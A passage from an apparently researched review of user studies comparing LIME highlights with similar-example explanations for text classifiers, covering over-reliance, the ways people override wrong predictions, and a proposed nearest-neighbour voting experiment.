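|---|---|---|
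| People alone | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| People with LIME scores | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| People with similar examples | 71.2 | 71.1 |

People did better with examples than they or the model did alone. Copying the nearest example's true label would have given only 60% accuracy on biographies and 63% on incomes, so people must have done more than copy. The sample is small, though. On biographies, the two formats differ by seven decisions out of 104.

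The difference arose mainly when the model was wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance, and Chen and colleagues' breakdown shows how often people ended up with the right answer anyway:

| | Model wrong (39 decisions): right alone | Right with explanation | Model right (65 decisions): right alone | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, LIME | 17 | 9 | 47 | 58 |
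| Biographies, examples | 20 | 19 | 41 | 55 |
| Incomes, LIME | 14 | 7 | 48 | 56 |
| Incomes, examples | 18 | 15 | 47 | 59 |

Both formats helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, people shown LIME scores gave about half as many correct answers as they had alone, while people shown examples gave only slightly fewer.

No one in the experiment saw a prediction without an explanation, so LIME may have caused the over-reliance or may only have failed to prevent over-reliance that the prediction alone would have caused. Participants also always did the round without help first, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing each case a second time. Neither problem affects the comparison between LIME and examples, because each participant used both, in random order.

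### Three routes to overriding the model

From what participants said, Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which people rejected a prediction.

Participants sometimes relied on their own strong opinions instead of the model's prediction. One knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Highlights seem to have interfered with such opinions. One participant said that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading on.

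On the second route, people found fault with the explanation. With LIME, they asked whether the scores made sense. One participant noticed that the model gave weight to "university" but not to "adjunct". With examples, they compared cases and sometimes learned something new. One participant saw that a biography and an example mentioned the same organisation, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher. Finding fault did not always prevent mistakes. In ten biography decisions, people with highlights switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in four of these they had disagreed with the highlights.

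The third route was to notice that the model was unreliable. The examples made this easy, because people could see whether the model had mislabelled them. In 23 decisions the model had mislabelled both examples, and its prediction for the new case was wrong every time. People answered 20 of these correctly, compared with 15 when they worked alone.

This warning accounts for most of the examples' advantage. In the other 55 decisions where the model was wrong, people with examples went from 23 correct answers (42%) to 14 (25%). The drop with LIME was only slightly larger, from 40% to 21%. The numbers are small, but similar examples seem to protect people mainly when they reveal the model's past mistakes.

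Chen and colleagues also suggest that examples particularly help people who know little about a task. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But this gain of 8.7 points is slightly smaller than the average gain, and people chosen for their low scores tend to do better the next time anyway.

Nearly three quarters of the participants used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts, so they may have been more willing than most people to doubt a model. Thinking aloud probably also made them pay more attention than they would at work. Both explanations were post-hoc, since the forest did not use the two displayed examples to make its prediction. The experiment therefore compares two explanation formats and does not test models that are transparent by design.

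### Studies that favour other explanations

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran a much larger experiment and got a different result. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 to predict which kind of tree dominated an area of forest. Each person judged 32 cases, answering before and after seeing the model's prediction. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw one of four kinds, including nearest neighbours and scores for each feature's contribution.

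The extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, judges explanations by whether they help people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. Feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations did on tasks people knew more about, but on unfamiliar tasks many explanations met none of them.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how Wang and Yin chose their examples. Wang and Yin showed only items the model had labelled correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another. People therefore never saw the model's mistakes and could not use the third route, and the examples may not have been very similar to the case. In the 55 decisions without a clear warning, examples worked little better than LIME, which fits this explanation. A direct test would change only how examples are selected,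 and neither study did this.

Examples can also do harm. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people relied more on the AI when it was confident but wrong if they saw examples rather than explanations based on features or rules.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, two nearest neighbours by 8, and random highlights by 7. The margins of error overlap, so this experiment shows no clear advantage for either LIME highlights or nearest neighbours.

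People decided better with random highlights, even though these carried no information about which words mattered to the model. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined random highlights that helped because they signalled whether the classifier was right. In this experiment, much of the benefit of highlighting may not have depended on which words were marked.

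Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation would not help a perfectly rational person who could see the whole text and knew how labels depend on texts. It can only help people use information they would otherwise miss. When the researchers reanalysed an experiment on whether product reviews were favourable, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People can usually tell whether a review is favourable without help, so even a perfectly faithful account of why a classifier called a film review positive might not improve their judgement of it. Guo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI help, which found no significant improvement from explanations.

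Newer work has also found little benefit from highlighting. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people who judged tutoring with an AI system's help. Highlighting alone had no significant effect, and highlighting combined with written reasons helped modestly. In most conditions, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right about 80% of the time.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison with 14 AI models in place of people. On the income task, people had done best with similar examples, less well with no help, and worst with highlights. Four models reproduced this order exactly, and the other ten came fairly close. The biography task was not a useful test because the models did well without any help. The models' agreement is at best weak support for the human result, and the failure on biographies is a reason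 for caution about using AI models in place of people to evaluate explanations of text classifiers.

### Recognising propaganda with prototypes

Das and colleagues tested their prototype network on people recruited online. They chose 20 sentences so that half were propaganda and the network classified half correctly. Participants said whether each sentence was propaganda. Some also saw five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw the prediction as well. Das and colleagues warned them that the network was wrong half the time, and collected 540 responses in all.

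Without help, people were right in 59% of cases. Five random training sentences lowered this to 44%, so irrelevant examples can be worse than none. The effect of the real explanations depended on the model:

| Sentences considered | Accuracy with examples and prediction |
|---|---|
| Model always wrong | 26% |
| Model right on 75% | 67% |
| Model always right | 84% |

If people's accuracy rises in a straight line from 26% to 84% as the model's accuracy increases, the model has to be right about 57% of the time before its help does more good than harm. When the model was always wrong, people who saw the examples without the prediction were right in 38% of cases, so the examples alone were enough to mislead them, despite the warning. Some of the drop may have occurred because the ten sentences that fooled the model were also harder for people.

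This experiment comes closest of all these to testing an ante-hoc explanation, because the prototypes determined the predictions. The over-reliance shows that a person can read an explanation that is faithful to the model's last step and still accept a wrong label. This can happen because a faithful explanation of a mistake often consists of plausible reasons for it.

### Predicting the model

Das and colleagues also asked people to predict the network's answer. They were right 50% of the time with the examples and 43.3% of the time with random sentences. Guessing would have given 40%. Fewer people had no idea what to answer when they saw the examples (8%, compared with 23.3%). But people predicted the network's answer less accurately when it was wrong (43%) than when it was right (57%), and users most need to predict it when it is wrong.

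Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture as related to baseball. In the last of three rounds, people who also saw the picture's four nearest neighbours averaged 14.3 correct predictions out of 20, compared with 12.8 for people who saw the picture alone. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so a person who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

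Seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions of the model but made them worse at recognising baseball themselves. Their own accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first round, before they saw any neighbours, to about 93% afterwards, while the other group's stayed near 98%. An experimenter who measured only the predictions would have missed this decline.

### Liking the explanation

Chen and colleagues asked their participants which format they preferred. Eleven chose LIME, ten chose examples, and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred LIME, seven had made better decisions with examples. Several people found LIME easier to take in, which may partly explain why it misled them.

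Specialists can find highlighted words unhelpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by type of study. A transformer suggested a type and highlighted words in the abstract according to its last-layer attention weights. The experts' average ratings for the helpfulness of the highlights were at most about 3 out of 5 and often close to 2, while their ratings for the model's predicted probability averaged above 4.

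The experts found coloured backgrounds more helpful than bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely. On a workload questionnaire, frustration averaged 49.4 with bars and 27.8 with no highlights. But Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether any display made the experts more accurate. Their model was also very good, with an average F1 of 0.97, so the experts had little reason to study its explanations.

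In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake product reviews, the vast majority of participants judged highlighting negatively. They mainly complained that the coloured words did not connect to any reasoning. A few liked highlights because they were quick to read.

### Would a real vote help more?

None of these experiments gave people a classifier that predicts by nearest-neighbour vote. Chen and colleagues' participants did best with nearest neighbours, but that result isn't good evidence for such a classifier, because the most useful warning in the experiment depended on the model not predicting by vote.

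In one case, the forest predicted "teacher" for a biography whose two neighbours were both professors. A participant noticed that all three biographies mentioned sophisticated art venues and correctly overrode the prediction. A vote between the two neighbours would have predicted "professor" and avoided the error. But with voting, a reader can never see a majority of neighbours that contradicts the prediction, because the majority determines it. When the vote is unanimous and wrong, every text the reader sees supports the wrong label.

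Readers of a vote can still notice when the count is close or the neighbours don't really resemble the input. A developer could also have the program remove each neighbour from the index in turn, take a new vote on its label, and print the result next to the true label. Like Chen and colleagues' participants, readers would then see whether the classifier tends to make mistakes on texts similar to the input.

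An experiment could test this with two groups, using the same encoder and inputs for both. One group would see a softmax classifier's prediction with the neighbours as illustrations, and the other would see the vote with the neighbours that decided it. The experiment would measure how many wrong predictions each group rejects and how many right ones it keeps. It would also need a small k, because people in Chen and colleagues' study saw only two examples, and some votes involve dozens.
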